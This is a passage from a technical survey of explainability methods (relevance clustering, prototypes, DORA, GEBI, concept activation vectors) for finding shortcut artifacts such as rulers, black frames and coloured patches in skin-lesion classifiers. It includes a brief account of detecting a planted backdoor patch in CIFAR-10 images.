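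An example from ImageNet shows how this can expose a shortcut. In a photograph of a safe, a VGG16 network had relevance along a horizontal band containing a faint watermark. The photographs that activated the channels involved most strongly contained various white strokes, but those in which the channels were most *relevant* contained white strokes in written characters, which pointed to the watermark. Achtibat and colleagues then looked for other classes in which one of these channels was relevant and found similar watermarks, some barely visible, on whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The channel's role depended on the class, though, as it also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

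People can use these explanations, at least when they know what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues trained two networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They showed explanations to people recruited online, 25 for each method, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. People who saw the channel explanations answered correctly in 89% of the cases where the border had an effect and 73% of the cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, the figures were 75% and 53%. People who saw Integrated Gradients, another heatmap method, did little better than guessing but reported the most confidence in their answers. The channel explanations were rated the least clear. Because the question named the border, the study doesn't show how often people would notice an artifact they hadn't been told about.

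Interpreting channels one by one also assumes that each detects a single feature, but one channel may respond to several unrelated features, and several channels may detect the same one. Some systems, including SemanticLens, use large general-purpose models to describe channels automatically.

### Prototypes of a class

Spectral clustering assigns each photograph to a group, but it doesn't directly measure how typical the photograph is. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced, do both. For each class, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to the latent relevances of the training images. Such a mixture describes a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

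*p*(*r*) = Σᵢ λᵢ *N*(*r*; μᵢ, *C*ᵢ)

Each cluster *i* has a centre μᵢ, a covariance matrix *C*ᵢ that describes its width and shape, and a weight λᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The centre is a *prototype*, a typical pattern of channel use. Since a centre is an average, the analyst looks at the training images closest to it, together with CRP pictures of its most relevant channels.

The density *p*(*r*) is low for a prediction that resembles none of the prototypes. Subtracting the nearest prototype from *r* shows which channels differ and by how much. Suppose the melanoma class has a ruler prototype at (0.85, 0.15) and a lesion prototype at (0.1, 0.9), using the two channels from the earlier example. A photograph at (0.6, 0.4) is nearest to the ruler prototype, but has 0.25 less relevance for tick marks and 0.25 more for dark blobs than that prototype.

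Prototypes can reveal shortcuts that are too common to appear as outliers. For the ImageNet class "carton", Dreyer and colleagues found that the most characteristic channel of the class's prototype responded to a grey Chinese watermark laid over the whole picture. A search for outliers might miss this watermark because the classifier normally uses it for this class. The outliers in this class included pictures of cats sitting in cartons, in which the cat's features raised the "carton" score.

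Pahde and colleagues had the same problem with electrocardiograms. They inserted a burst of constant signal into half the recordings with one diagnosis. SpRAy on latent relevances grouped the altered recordings into a coherent cluster, but didn't clearly separate it from the other recordings. PCX produced a prototype that relied on the inserted signal and covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share that they had altered.

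The analyst has to choose the number of prototypes. Using more describes the class in finer detail, but the prototypes then change more when the training images change. Dreyer and colleagues also caution that covariance estimates become unstable with few images, which could be a serious limitation for the rarer skin diagnoses. A full covariance matrix for 1,024 channels has about 525,000 distinct entries, and ISIC 2019 has only 239 dermatofibroma images from which to estimate them.

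### Clustering images and clustering channels

Pooled relevances form a table with one row per photograph and one column per channel. The following invented table has four photographs and three channels:

| Photograph | Tick marks | Straight edges | Pigment network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ruler) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 (ruler) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 (no ruler) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 (no ruler) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

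Comparing rows shows which images to group together. Photographs 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while photographs 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0.20. Channels can be grouped the same way by comparing columns. "Tick marks" and "straight edges" have a similarity of 0.95 because the classifier uses them in the same photographs, while "tick marks" and "pigment network" have a similarity of 0.20.

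Clustering images can group, for example, melanomas that the network recognised partly by a ruler. This gives an auditor a set of affected photographs, which can also be a starting point for labelling more. Clustering channels can group the parts of the network that detect rulers, which is useful when an artifact accounts for too small a share of the relevance in each photograph to define a group of images.

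Clustering channels also takes less computation than clustering photographs when the dataset is large. The 12,875 photographs of benign moles in ISIC 2019 form about 83 million pairs, while the 1,024 channels form about 524,000 regardless of the number of photographs.

DORA, short for "data-agnostic representation analysis", clusters channels by activation instead of relevance. It begins by finding inputs that activate each channel as strongly as possible. These can be photographs from a dataset, or synthetic images that an algorithm makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the activation. Next, the software shows the network the preferred inputs of channel *i* and records the average activation of every channel in the layer. This gives a list *v*ᵢ. The distance between two channels is

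*d*(*i*, *j*) = √((1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)) / 2)

If two channels both detect rulers, each will respond strongly to the inputs that most activate the other, so their lists will be similar and the distance between them will be close to 0. An outlier-detection algorithm then searches for channels far from the rest, on the assumption that most channels detect features of the objects the network was trained to recognise. A channel that detects watermarks or rulers should therefore be an outlier.

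Synthetic images let researchers analyse a network without its training data, and can reveal features that an available dataset lacks. Bykov and colleagues describe a channel in the CLIP network for which synthetic images showed *Star Wars* motifs. The ImageNet photographs that activated the channel most were misleading, because ImageNet had no *Star Wars* pictures.

To test DORA's distance, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of natural photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether outlier detection could pick out the ten digit outputs. With the version of the distance that compares two outputs at a time on real images, the average AUC over five detection algorithms was 0.90, compared with 0.80 for ordinary correlation. The AUC ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 depending on the algorithm. This was an easy test, because white digits on black differ much more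 from natural photographs than a ruler does from the skin beside it.

### Why relevance is usually preferred to activation

An activation shows that a feature is present, while relevance estimates how much the feature contributed to a particular score. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in a VGG16 network that all activated on buttons. In a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", and a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. In a picture of a laptop, relevance for "laptop" was almost the reverse. The fourth channel contributed little to either class and mattered mainly for typewriters. Clustering by activation would group all four channels, although the network uses them to distinguish the classes.

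Clustering skin images by activation could likewise produce a large and conspicuous hair cluster, even if hair had almost no effect on the diagnosis.

Anders and colleagues tested an activation-based detector on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the shortcut version, they added a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels to 25% of the aeroplane pictures. In the backdoor version, they added the patch to 10% of all pictures and relabelled them as "aeroplane". A backdoor is a trigger that someone plants in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

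They trained a small network on each version and applied a method called Spectral Signature to the activations. For all the images labelled "aeroplane", it subtracts the average activation *ā* and finds the direction *v* in which the activations vary most. Each image with activations *a* then gets the outlier score

τ = ((*a* − *ā*) · *v*)²

which is unrelated to the separability score, despite the shared symbol. The score identified the backdoor images perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. For the shortcut images, the AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

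The labels explain much of the difference. A backdoor image labelled "aeroplane" may show a frog or a truck with a patch added, so its activations are far from those of real aeroplanes. Spectral Signature can find the image because of the frog or truck, without detecting the patch. A shortcut image with the same label shows an aeroplane with a small patch in the corner, and most of its activations are ordinary. An image of a melanoma beside a ruler is similar, because its label is correct and the lesion is evidence for that label.

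This experiment shows that one activation-based method failed on one artificial shortcut. Anders and colleagues didn't run SpRAy on the same images, so we can't tell from this experiment whether clustering by relevance would have succeeded. The networks were also weak, with accuracies below 50% on unaltered test images.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevances and activations more directly. They fitted PCX prototypes to each for groups of related animal classes in ImageNet, then measured how well low density under the prototypes identified images from other classes in the same group. Across three network designs, LRP relevances gave AUCs between 71 and 83, while activations gave AUCs between 54 and 61, where 50 is chance. Activation prototypes changed less when refitted to different subsets of the images, but a prototype can be stable without being informative. The test used unfamiliar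 animals rather than artifacts, so it supports the preference for relevances but doesn't show how much they help with finding shortcuts.

### Pixels and channels compared on melanoma images

Pahde and colleagues compared these approaches on skin images in 2025, using a ResNet50 classifier trained on ISIC 2019. They inserted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, into 20% of the melanoma images so that they would know the location of at least one artifact. They analysed only the melanoma class.

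The pixel analysis used LRP heatmaps, with relevance summed over the three colour channels. The latent analysis took the relevances after the third main block and max-pooled them. Both analyses measured cosine distances between images and plotted the results in two dimensions.

| What they clustered | Measure | Artifacts that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Images, by pixels | Relevance | Microscope circle |
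| Images, by channels | Relevance | Microscope circle, rulers |
| Channels | Activation (DORA) | Rulers, white hair |
| Channels | Relevance | Rulers, bluish tint |

The circle surrounds the lesion in roughly the same place each time, so pixel heatmaps were enough to group the images containing it. The latent cluster for the circle contained more varied images. Rulers formed a cluster only in the latent analysis. Pahde and colleagues marked the same ruler images on the pixel plot and found them scattered across it.

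The two-ruler example predicts this pattern, which is good evidence that clustering by latent relevance can reveal a shortcut that clustering by pixel relevance does not. But the evidence is limited to plots of a single network, with no count of how many ruler images were in the cluster. The latent analysis also differed from the pixel analysis in both using deeper features and discarding their positions. A third analysis, with latent relevances left unpooled, would show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

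Clustering channels also revealed white hair and the bluish tint. Activation and relevance both picked out rulers, so activations can also help find artifacts. The tint may have no clear location, so a pixel heatmap might represent it poorly. A dermatologist also needs to assess the tint, because a blue cast from the camera is an artifact but a blue-white veil over a lesion is a recognised sign of melanoma.

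Neither way of clustering was consistently better in other medical images. Pahde and colleagues artificially brightened some chest X-rays, and clustering the images by latent relevance isolated the altered ones. Clustering channels revealed no outlier, and pictures of the relevant channels didn't make the brightness apparent. The opposite happened in *Reveal to Revise*, an earlier study in which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays. Radiographers had placed a lead letter "L" beside some of the hands. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, which makes the letter larger beside a small child's hand, so a network could estimate age from the letter's size. CRP pictures of the channels showed that the network used the letter, but SpRAy produced no corresponding cluster of images.

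## Which artifacts clustering found in skin images, and which were already known

Pahde and colleagues gave the algorithm no list of artifacts in their 2025 melanoma experiment, yet one of its clearest clusters contained a circle they had added to the images. Whether an artifact is unanticipated depends on who might have anticipated it. An artifact is *unlisted* if the algorithm received no information about it, *unsuspected* if the investigators didn't have it in mind before looking at the clusters, and *unreported* if no earlier publication had described it.

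The circle was only unlisted. The sky-coloured strips around the aeroplane photographs were probably unlisted, unsuspected and unreported, since Lapuschkin and colleagues' own software had created them and the team had gone through the heatmaps by hand without noticing them. A hospital with a new collection of images mainly needs a method that works without a list of artifacts. To show that clustering has added to what people know about the ISIC images, an artifact must also be unsuspected or unreported. An artifact may also be familiar as an object but not as a shortcut. Everyone who works with skin images has seen rulers in them, but a particular network may or may not use them.

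### Clustering photographs together with their heatmaps

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, adapted SpRAy to skin images and called their version GEBI, for "global explanations for bias identification". Bissoto and colleagues had shown that networks could still classify skin images with the lesion blacked out, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues hoped to find out what the networks were using instead, which nobody had identified.

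They object that SpRAy may group a ruler at the bottom of the frame with an unusual structure at the lower edge of a lesion, because a heatmap shows where the relevance is but not what is there. Using latent relevances is one way to avoid this. GEBI uses a simpler method, clustering each photograph together with its heatmap.

Like SpRAy, GEBI analyses one class at a time. Mikołajczyk and colleagues first enhanced the contrast of the photographs to bring out clinical structures and correct differences in white balance. They then used Isomap to reduce the long list of numbers representing each photograph to a short one. They didn't shrink the photographs, as SpRAy does with heatmaps, because shrinking erases small structures and leaves the overall colours, which are similar from one lesion to the next.

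Isomap links each item to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two items along the links. It then gives every item a few coordinates, chosen so that the straight-line distances between them match the distances along the links as closely as possible. Suppose four heatmaps each have five cells in a row and a bright spot two cells wide, which moves one cell to the right each time:

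| Heatmap | Straight-line distance from A | Distance from A along the links |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| C (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.83 |
| D (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 4.24 |

C and D are equally far from A in straight-line distance, because neither overlaps it, but D is farther along the links. A single coordinate with the values 0, 1.41, 2.83 and 4.24 reproduces all the distances along the links, so one number, in effect the position of the spot, can replace five. However, Isomap doesn't help with artifacts that move around. In this example, it puts the two most distant spots even farther apart.

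GEBI reduces each photograph to 10 numbers and each heatmap to 20, and joins them into a list of 30. The squared distance between two such lists is the sum of two parts:

*d*² = *d*²(photographs) + *d*²(heatmaps)

Suppose a photograph with a ruler at the bottom and one with an unusual structure there have identical heatmaps, but the photographs themselves are 3 units apart. The distance between them is 0 in SpRAy and 3 in GEBI. If a second ruler photograph has the same heatmap and is only 1 unit from the first, GEBI will tend to group the two ruler photographs.

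The same sum can also group photographs that only look alike. Two images with a black border may end up close together even if the border affected only one of the predictions. If the coordinates for the photographs vary much more than those for the heatmaps, the clusters will mostly reflect how the photographs look. A GEBI cluster therefore provides weaker evidence than a SpRAy cluster does that the network treats its images the same way, and it needs a separate test.

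### The four clusters

Mikołajczyk and colleagues applied GEBI to a DenseNet121, a standard convolutional network, which distinguished benign from malignant lesions with an AUC of 0.869. They tried several versions of LRP and a closely related method, deep Taylor decomposition, with similar results, and used the latter for the heatmaps they published. Of the seven clustering algorithms they tried, spectral clustering and k-means worked best. They chose the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one barely improves the fit. This gave four:

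- dark lesions with a clear border;
- heavily textured lesions with many visible structures;
- images with a round or rectangular black frame;
- mostly light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler, and sometimes with a single hair or blue markings.

The researchers welcomed the two clusters without artifacts, because the images seemed to be grouped by the lesions themselves. They concentrated instead on the frames and rulers. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it favours artifacts that people already recognise. For example, a difference in lighting between two clinics could also separate dark lesions from light ones, and nobody would notice it by looking for foreign objects.

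The cluster with the rulers is hard to interpret. The rulers, hairs and blue pen marks in it have little in common, but the lesions are pale throughout. Clustering may have grouped the images by this paleness, and rulers may be common among them for some other reason. Mikołajczyk and colleagues don't count how many images in each cluster contain an artifact, so we can't tell how much more common rulers are in this cluster than elsewhere.

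They also compared GEBI with simpler versions, asking for four clusters each time:

| What they clustered | How they reduced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | Shrinking | Two main clusters, and two with 14 and 4 images |
| Photographs | Shrinking | One main cluster, two with 10 and 1 images, and one empty |
| Heatmaps | Isomap | Four clusters of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
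| Photographs | Isomap | Four clusters, mostly by colour |
| Both | Isomap | The four clusters listed above |

Images with black frames clustered together only when the photographs and heatmaps were combined. This supports the idea behind GEBI, but the comparison is a little unfair to SpRAy, which normally uses the eigengap to choose the number of clusters. Small clusters are also not necessarily a failure, since one revealed the aeroplane strips. Mikołajczyk and colleagues give the sizes of the two small heatmap clusters but don't describe what their 18 images had in common.

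It is also surprising that the frames were scattered among the heatmap clusters, because a frame stays at the edge of the image and should be easy to group by position. Pixel heatmaps were enough to isolate the microscope circle in the 2025 experiment, but that circle was artificial, while the natural frames vary in shape and width. The network may also have relied on the frame in some photographs and ignored it in others.

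### Adding frames, rulers and red circles

The clusters suggested that the network might be using frames and rulers. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tested this *counterfactually*, by checking how the prediction would have differed if one thing in the image had been different. Since it is hard to remove an artifact cleanly, they added artifacts instead and compared the network's outputs before and after. The output runs from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant.

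They added the same black frame to every image, and ruler marks at slightly different sizes, angles and positions. For comparison, they also placed a red circle at a random position on the skin or the lesion. Red circles don't occur naturally in the ISIC archive, so the network couldn't have learned to associate them with a diagnosis. The test used 884 randomly selected images. The changes are in percentage points:

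| Added artifact | True diagnosis | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.27 | 15.51 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.50 | 12.78 |

The frame pushed predictions towards malignant, so frames would mainly cause false alarms with this network. The number of benign images that the network classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report this increase of 197 as 22.3% of the 884 images. The frame usually covers no part of the lesion, so the network was responding to something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

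The size of the effect is convincing, but the red circle is not an ideal comparison. A frame changes far more pixels than a small circle, and any large alteration might disrupt a network's predictions. Testing a grey or skin-coloured frame of the same size would show how much of the 31-point effect was specific to the black frame.

The red circle is a much better comparison for rulers, and the result undermines the hypothesis. On average, a ruler changed the output no more than the circle, which the network had never seen. The largest changes were somewhat greater for rulers, so a few predictions may depend on them. In a handful of cases, the ruler changed the decision from malignant to benign, the opposite of what we would expect if the network had learned that doctors measure the lesions that worry them. If the averages are signed, these cases would also have cancelled out some of the effect.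 Still, the cluster full of rulers did not correspond to a strong ruler shortcut in this network.

Nauta and colleagues found signs of a ruler shortcut by accident, without clustering. They wanted to check that their software for painting skin over coloured patches didn't itself disturb the classifier, so they used it on random areas of images without patches. Most predictions hardly changed. When they looked at the outliers, they found a small number of images in which the paint had covered ruler marks and the predicted probability of malignancy had fallen sharply.

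### The coloured-patch cluster

In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which also covered hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues searched the ISIC 2019 images for shortcuts. They trained three networks, ran SpRAy on the latent relevances, and looked at CRP pictures of individual channels. For a VGG16 network, they show channels that responded to coloured patches, rulers and skin-marker ink. They had inserted a fourth artifact, the words "Clever Hans", into 10% of the melanoma images.

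Pictures of the channels revealed all three of the reported natural artifacts. Clustering images with SpRAy is credited with revealing only one of them, the patches, which appeared as an isolated cluster of training images.

The circumstances in which the cluster appeared make it more informative than a single plot would be. Pahde and colleagues corrected the network for one artifact at a time. They retrained its last layers with a penalty for sensitivity to the artifact's pixels, then measured how much of the relevance still fell on each artifact:

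| Artifacts corrected so far | Relevance on ink | Relevance on patches | Relevance on rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% |
| Ink | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Ink and patches | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Ink, patches and rulers | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% |

In the SpRAy plot made after correcting for ink, when 35.0% of the relevance was still on the patches, the patch images formed a separate cluster. After the correction for patches, which reduced the figure to 16.8%, the cluster disappeared. Only the network had changed between the two plots, so the cluster must have depended on how the network used the patches, and not simply on how the photographs looked. That distinction is harder to make with GEBI, because the photographs themselves are part of what it clusters.

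The result also illustrates the advantage of clustering relevances rather than activations. Retraining only the last layers does not change the activations in the convolutional layers, so clustering those activations would have given the same clusters before and after retraining. The relevances changed because LRP computes them backward from the output, through the retrained layers.

The table may also explain why Pahde and colleagues report a cluster for patches but none for ink or rulers. Patches received by far the largest share of the relevance, so they were most likely to set a group of images apart. This is a guess based on one network, and the plot doesn't include a count of the patch images that the cluster contained or missed.

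### What researchers had already reported

Pahde and colleagues call patches, rulers and ink "well-known", citing a 2022 analysis of the ISIC datasets by Cassidy and colleagues, but all three were in print much earlier. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, a 2019 ISIC workshop talk by Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, included a slide of confounders with pictures of dark borders, staining, rulers and colour markers, taken from a survey that Mishra and Celebi published in 2016. Apart from hair, that slide covers every natural artifact that GEBI or *Reveal to Revise* reported in skin images.

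In their 2020 labelling study, Bissoto and colleagues noted that earlier work had already pointed out the artifacts and their possible effect on classifiers.

Researchers working on segmentation, the task of outlining the lesion, had already run into the same kinds of objects. A program that selects whatever stands out from the skin can easily outline a bright disc instead of the lesion. *Frequency and Spatial domain based Saliency for Pigmented Skin Lesion Segmentation* (Khan, 2020) lists hair, colour charts and black frames among the obstacles to outlining. Khan also reports that Ahn and colleagues had replaced colour charts with skin pixels by hand before running their program, and that a program by Fan and colleagues made errors on images with charts, so all of these researchers had noticed the charts without needing an explanation of a neural network.

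Rieger and colleagues had also shown that a classifier relied on the patches, which is different from noticing them in the images. In work first circulated in September 2019, they used individual heatmaps to show this, and then trained the classifier not to use the patches. Reading heatmaps one by one was enough in this case, probably because the patches are large, bright and common.

The coloured patches in ISIC 2019 are better described as a known artifact on which Anders and colleagues tested a correction than as a SpRAy discovery. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, from December 2020, they introduce the patches as a known problem, note that they occur only beside benign moles, and go straight on to suppressing their effect. Elsewhere in the paper they cite the work by Rieger and colleagues. One sentence could still suggest that SpRAy discovered the patches, because it lists "colored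 band-aids" among artifacts "known (and in this paper discovered)" in popular datasets. The same list includes shirt collars in a set of face photographs and the mannequin head in ImageNet, which SpRAy did find.

### Which findings were new

The skin findings, including those from the 2025 melanoma experiment, compare as follows:

| Artifact | Study | Unlisted | Unsuspected | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
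| Black frames | Mikołajczyk and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Rulers | Mikołajczyk and colleagues | Yes | Not recorded | No |
| Ink, hair | Mikołajczyk and colleagues | Yes | Not recorded | No |
| Coloured patches | Pahde and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| Microscope circle | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Rulers | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| White hair | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Not recorded | No |
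| Bluish tint | Pahde and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Not recorded | Possibly |

All of the artifacts were unlisted, but black frames were already suspected. Mikołajczyk and colleagues cite earlier work by Barata and colleagues, who examined skin images by hand and concluded that a network might be sensitive to black frames, skin tone and white reflections. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe their own result as confirming what many researchers had suspected. They added a measurement of the effect, a shift of about 31 percentage points, which is arguably more useful to someone building a classifier than another report of black frames.

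"Not recorded" appears so often because investigators rarely write down what they expect before they look at the clusters. Anyone who has worked with dermoscopic images will have seen rulers and hair and quickly recognise them in a row of thumbnails. A dated list of suspected artifacts, written before clustering, would let investigators tell which finds were unsuspected. It would be better still to show the clusters to people who had not seen the list.

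The bluish tint is the best candidate for a new finding, because no tint appears on the 2019 slide or among the seven artifacts that Bissoto and colleagues labelled. However, it may be a sign of disease rather than an artifact.

Rediscovering known artifacts still has some value because it shows that clustering can find real artifacts in skin images without a list of what to look for, as a hospital with an unfamiliar dataset would need to do. But the people reading the clusters already knew roughly what they might find, and the hospital's staff may not have that knowledge. The skin studies report no unexpected artifact as clear as the aeroplane strips.

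### Patches in photographs of schoolchildren

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features and bias*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) traced the coloured patches to the Study of Nevi in Children, or SONIC ("nevi" are moles). They downloaded the first 10,000 images in the ISIC archive, more than 9,000 of which came from this study. They report in their supplement that every downloaded image with a patch shows a benign mole on a child from SONIC.

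Scope, one of the study's investigators, describes its method in *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*. The researchers recruited children aged 11 to 14 from all the schools in Framingham, Massachusetts, and tracked some of their moles with ordinary and dermoscopic photographs until the children were 17. They wanted to learn how normal moles develop so that doctors could more easily recognise a melanoma that departs from the pattern.

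The patches occur only beside benign lesions because they come from SONIC, a study of schoolchildren, who rarely get melanoma. The study produced thousands of photographs of harmless moles. When ISIC combined these with photographs from clinics that see cancer patients, anything the SONIC photographers had placed in the frame became a sign of a harmless mole. Nobody could have seen the problem by looking at the SONIC images alone.

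The moles in the SONIC photographs also set them apart, because children's moles look different from those of adults. Scope reports that at age 11, 34% of the moles on the participants' backs had a globular pattern (small round clumps of pigment) and 11% had a reticular, or net-like, pattern. Another study found that among patients in their thirties, 20% of moles on the trunk were globular and 61% were reticular. A network could therefore recognise SONIC photographs partly by the moles. This might also explain why, in the experiments by Nauta and colleagues, lesions beside patches seemed easier to classify even after software had painted over the patches.

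A cluster that people label "coloured patch" may thus be partly a cluster of children's moles. In *Reveal to Revise*, the cluster dissolved when Pahde and colleagues penalised the network for using the patch pixels, which suggests that the patches mattered most there. Without such a test, people can easily attribute a cluster to the most conspicuous object in its photographs and overlook other features the photographs share.

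The number of these photographs in ISIC 2019 is less clear. Reimers and colleagues state that both the 2017 and the 2019 competition sets contain images with patches, but they don't give a number. They name three collections as sources of the 2019 training images, and SONIC is not among them. The count by Nauta and colleagues comes from a different selection of archive images, so it is weak evidence about the 2019 set.

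### Band-aids, charts or markers

People have given the objects several names:

| Work | Name |
|---|---|
| Slide in the 2019 talk by Bissoto and colleagues | Color markers |
| Bissoto and colleagues, 2020 | Patches applied to the patient skin |
| Khan, 2020 | Color charts, color calibrated charts |
| Anders and colleagues, 2020 | Colorful band-aids |
| Reimers and colleagues, 2021 | Colorful patches |
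| Nauta and colleagues, 2021 | Colour calibration charts |
| Pahde and colleagues, 2023 | Band-aid |

At least two of these names refer to the same objects. Rieger and colleagues published outlines of the patches, made with software that separates unusual colours from skin. Nauta and colleagues used these outlines to locate "colour calibration charts", and Reimers and colleagues used them to measure "colourful patches".

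The evidence that "band-aid" refers to the SONIC patches is strong but indirect. Anders and colleagues describe colourful objects beside the lesion in ISIC 2019 that occur only with benign moles. This closely matches the SONIC patches, and Reimers and colleagues confirm that the 2019 set contains some. But no shared set of outlines connects the two names. The link to Khan's colour charts is weaker, because Khan used the 2016 competition set and doesn't say which study the images came from.

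None of this establishes what the objects physically are. They could be band-aids, calibration charts that let software correct for the camera and lighting, or markers that might identify which mole is in the picture. Scope describes the recruitment, questionnaires, skin examinations and photography but never mentions coloured objects. The study's design doesn't help distinguish markers from charts, because researchers who photograph the same moles for several years have good reasons both to label them and to keep the colours comparable. The study's photographic protocol might settle the question.

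A cluster is only a set of example images, and people have to name what they show. People can agree on which images belong together and still disagree about what is in them. This also makes it harder to tell whether a finding is new. Someone who found a cluster of "band-aids" and searched the literature for that word could miss both the colour markers described in 2016 and the colour charts that Ahn and colleagues had erased by hand.

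What the patches are could matter a great deal to patients, though it makes no difference to the network, and researchers can insert or remove a patch without knowing what it is for. Doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them and might then put a dressing beside the lesion, so a network that treats dressings as a sign of a benign mole could be dangerous in an ordinary clinic. A calibration chart could appear beside any lesion in a clinic that standardises its colours. If the patches were stickers made for one study, they may rarely appear elsewhere, and the shortcut would then do most of its harm by inflating the classifier's test results.

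## Testing whether a cluster marks a shortcut

Suppose a cluster contains 200 photographs of benign moles, nearly all with a coloured patch. An auditor may want to conclude that the classifier uses the patch as a shortcut, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- the photographs share an artifact;
- their heatmaps have relevance on the artifact;
- changing the artifact would change the predictions.

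Looking through the photographs and heatmaps can support the claims about shared artifacts and relevance. The claim about changed predictions needs an experiment, because a heatmap breaks down the score for an existing photograph and doesn't measure what the score would be for a different one.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a mole beside a patch a score of 10 for benign and 2 for malignant, and LRP attributes 4 of the 10 points to the patch. If removing the patch removes those 4 points, the scores become 6 and 2, and the probability of "benign" is still 98%. The patch had 40% of the relevance, but the diagnosis didn't depend on it. The same classifier might give a melanoma without a patch a score of 3 for benign and 5 for malignant, which makes the probability of "benign" 12%. A patch that adds 4 points to the benign score raises this to 88%, and the classifier misses the melanoma.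 An artifact can therefore make no difference to the diagnoses in a cluster and still cause dangerous misdiagnoses in photographs outside the dataset.

The artifact that people notice in a cluster may also have little effect on the network's output anywhere. One GEBI cluster contained many rulers, but pasting rulers into photographs changed that network's output no more, on average, than pasting in red circles. Researchers have tested coloured patches more thoroughly, by changing both the network's internal activations and the photographs.

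### A direction for the patch

A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction in a layer's activations that separates images with a feature from images without it. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 to measure how sensitive a network is to a feature that someone has already named. A cluster can supply the example images, so a CAV is a natural next step after clustering.

An analyst records a layer's activations *a* for images with and without patches, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes *v*·*a* + *b* and predicts a patch if the result is positive. Its weights *v*, scaled to length 1, are the CAV. A simpler version, the Pattern-CAV, needs no classifier. It is the average activation for images with patches minus the average for images without them.

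For example, suppose a layer has one channel for coloured discs and another for pigment networks. The average activations are (0.9, 0.3) with a patch and (0.1, 0.3) without one. The difference is (0.8, 0), so the CAV is (1, 0), which points purely towards coloured discs.

The analyst can now simulate a patch by moving an image's activations along the CAV, from *a* to *a* + *cv*, and leaving the photograph itself alone. The later layers process the altered activations as usual. To suppress the patch, the analyst replaces the component along *v* with its average value in images without patches:

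*a*′ = *a* + (*v*·*z* − *v*·*a*) *v*

Here *z* is the average activation of those images. Anders and colleagues call this method projective class artifact compensation. It requires no retraining and changes activations only along *v*.

### Adding and removing the direction

Anders and colleagues applied the method to the coloured patches in ISIC 2019. They started with a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on the skin images for 100 epochs, holding back 10% for testing. Its test accuracy was 82.15%. They computed CAVs at the input (layer 0) and at layers 4 and 10 of the convolutional part, then measured the average probability of the true class and of melanocytic nevus, the benign mole that the patches accompany:

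| Layer | Average probability of | Unaltered | Direction added | Added, then projected out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | True class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0 | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | True class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | True class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | Melanocytic nevus | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

At layer 10, adding the patch direction made the network classify almost every image as a benign mole. At layer 0, it lowered both probabilities, so the vector only disrupted the network there. A single direction in raw pixels poorly describes an object whose position varies between images.

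However, the two averages at layer 10 can't both cover the same images. About half the images show benign moles, whose true class is melanocytic nevus. If the average nevus probability over all images is 0.94, the average true-class probability must be at least 0.45. The 0.11 figure makes sense if it covers only the other diagnoses. The layer 4 figures don't fit that reading either, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their exact size.

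The measurements also come from the whole training set, because the official test images had no public labels. The network was trained on about 90% of these images, which explains why it gave the true class an average probability of 0.97 when its test accuracy was 82%. Anders and colleagues point out that the network couldn't adapt to the projection because they didn't train it further. But its predictions may be more stable on familiar images than on new ones, so the near-complete recovery could be less complete on new images.

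A more basic problem is that the recovery is circular. Adding *cv* to the activations raises their component along *v* by *c*, and the projection then resets that component to a fixed value:

*a* + *cv* + (*v*·*z* − *v*·*a* − *c*) *v* = *a* + (*v*·*z* − *v*·*a*) *v*

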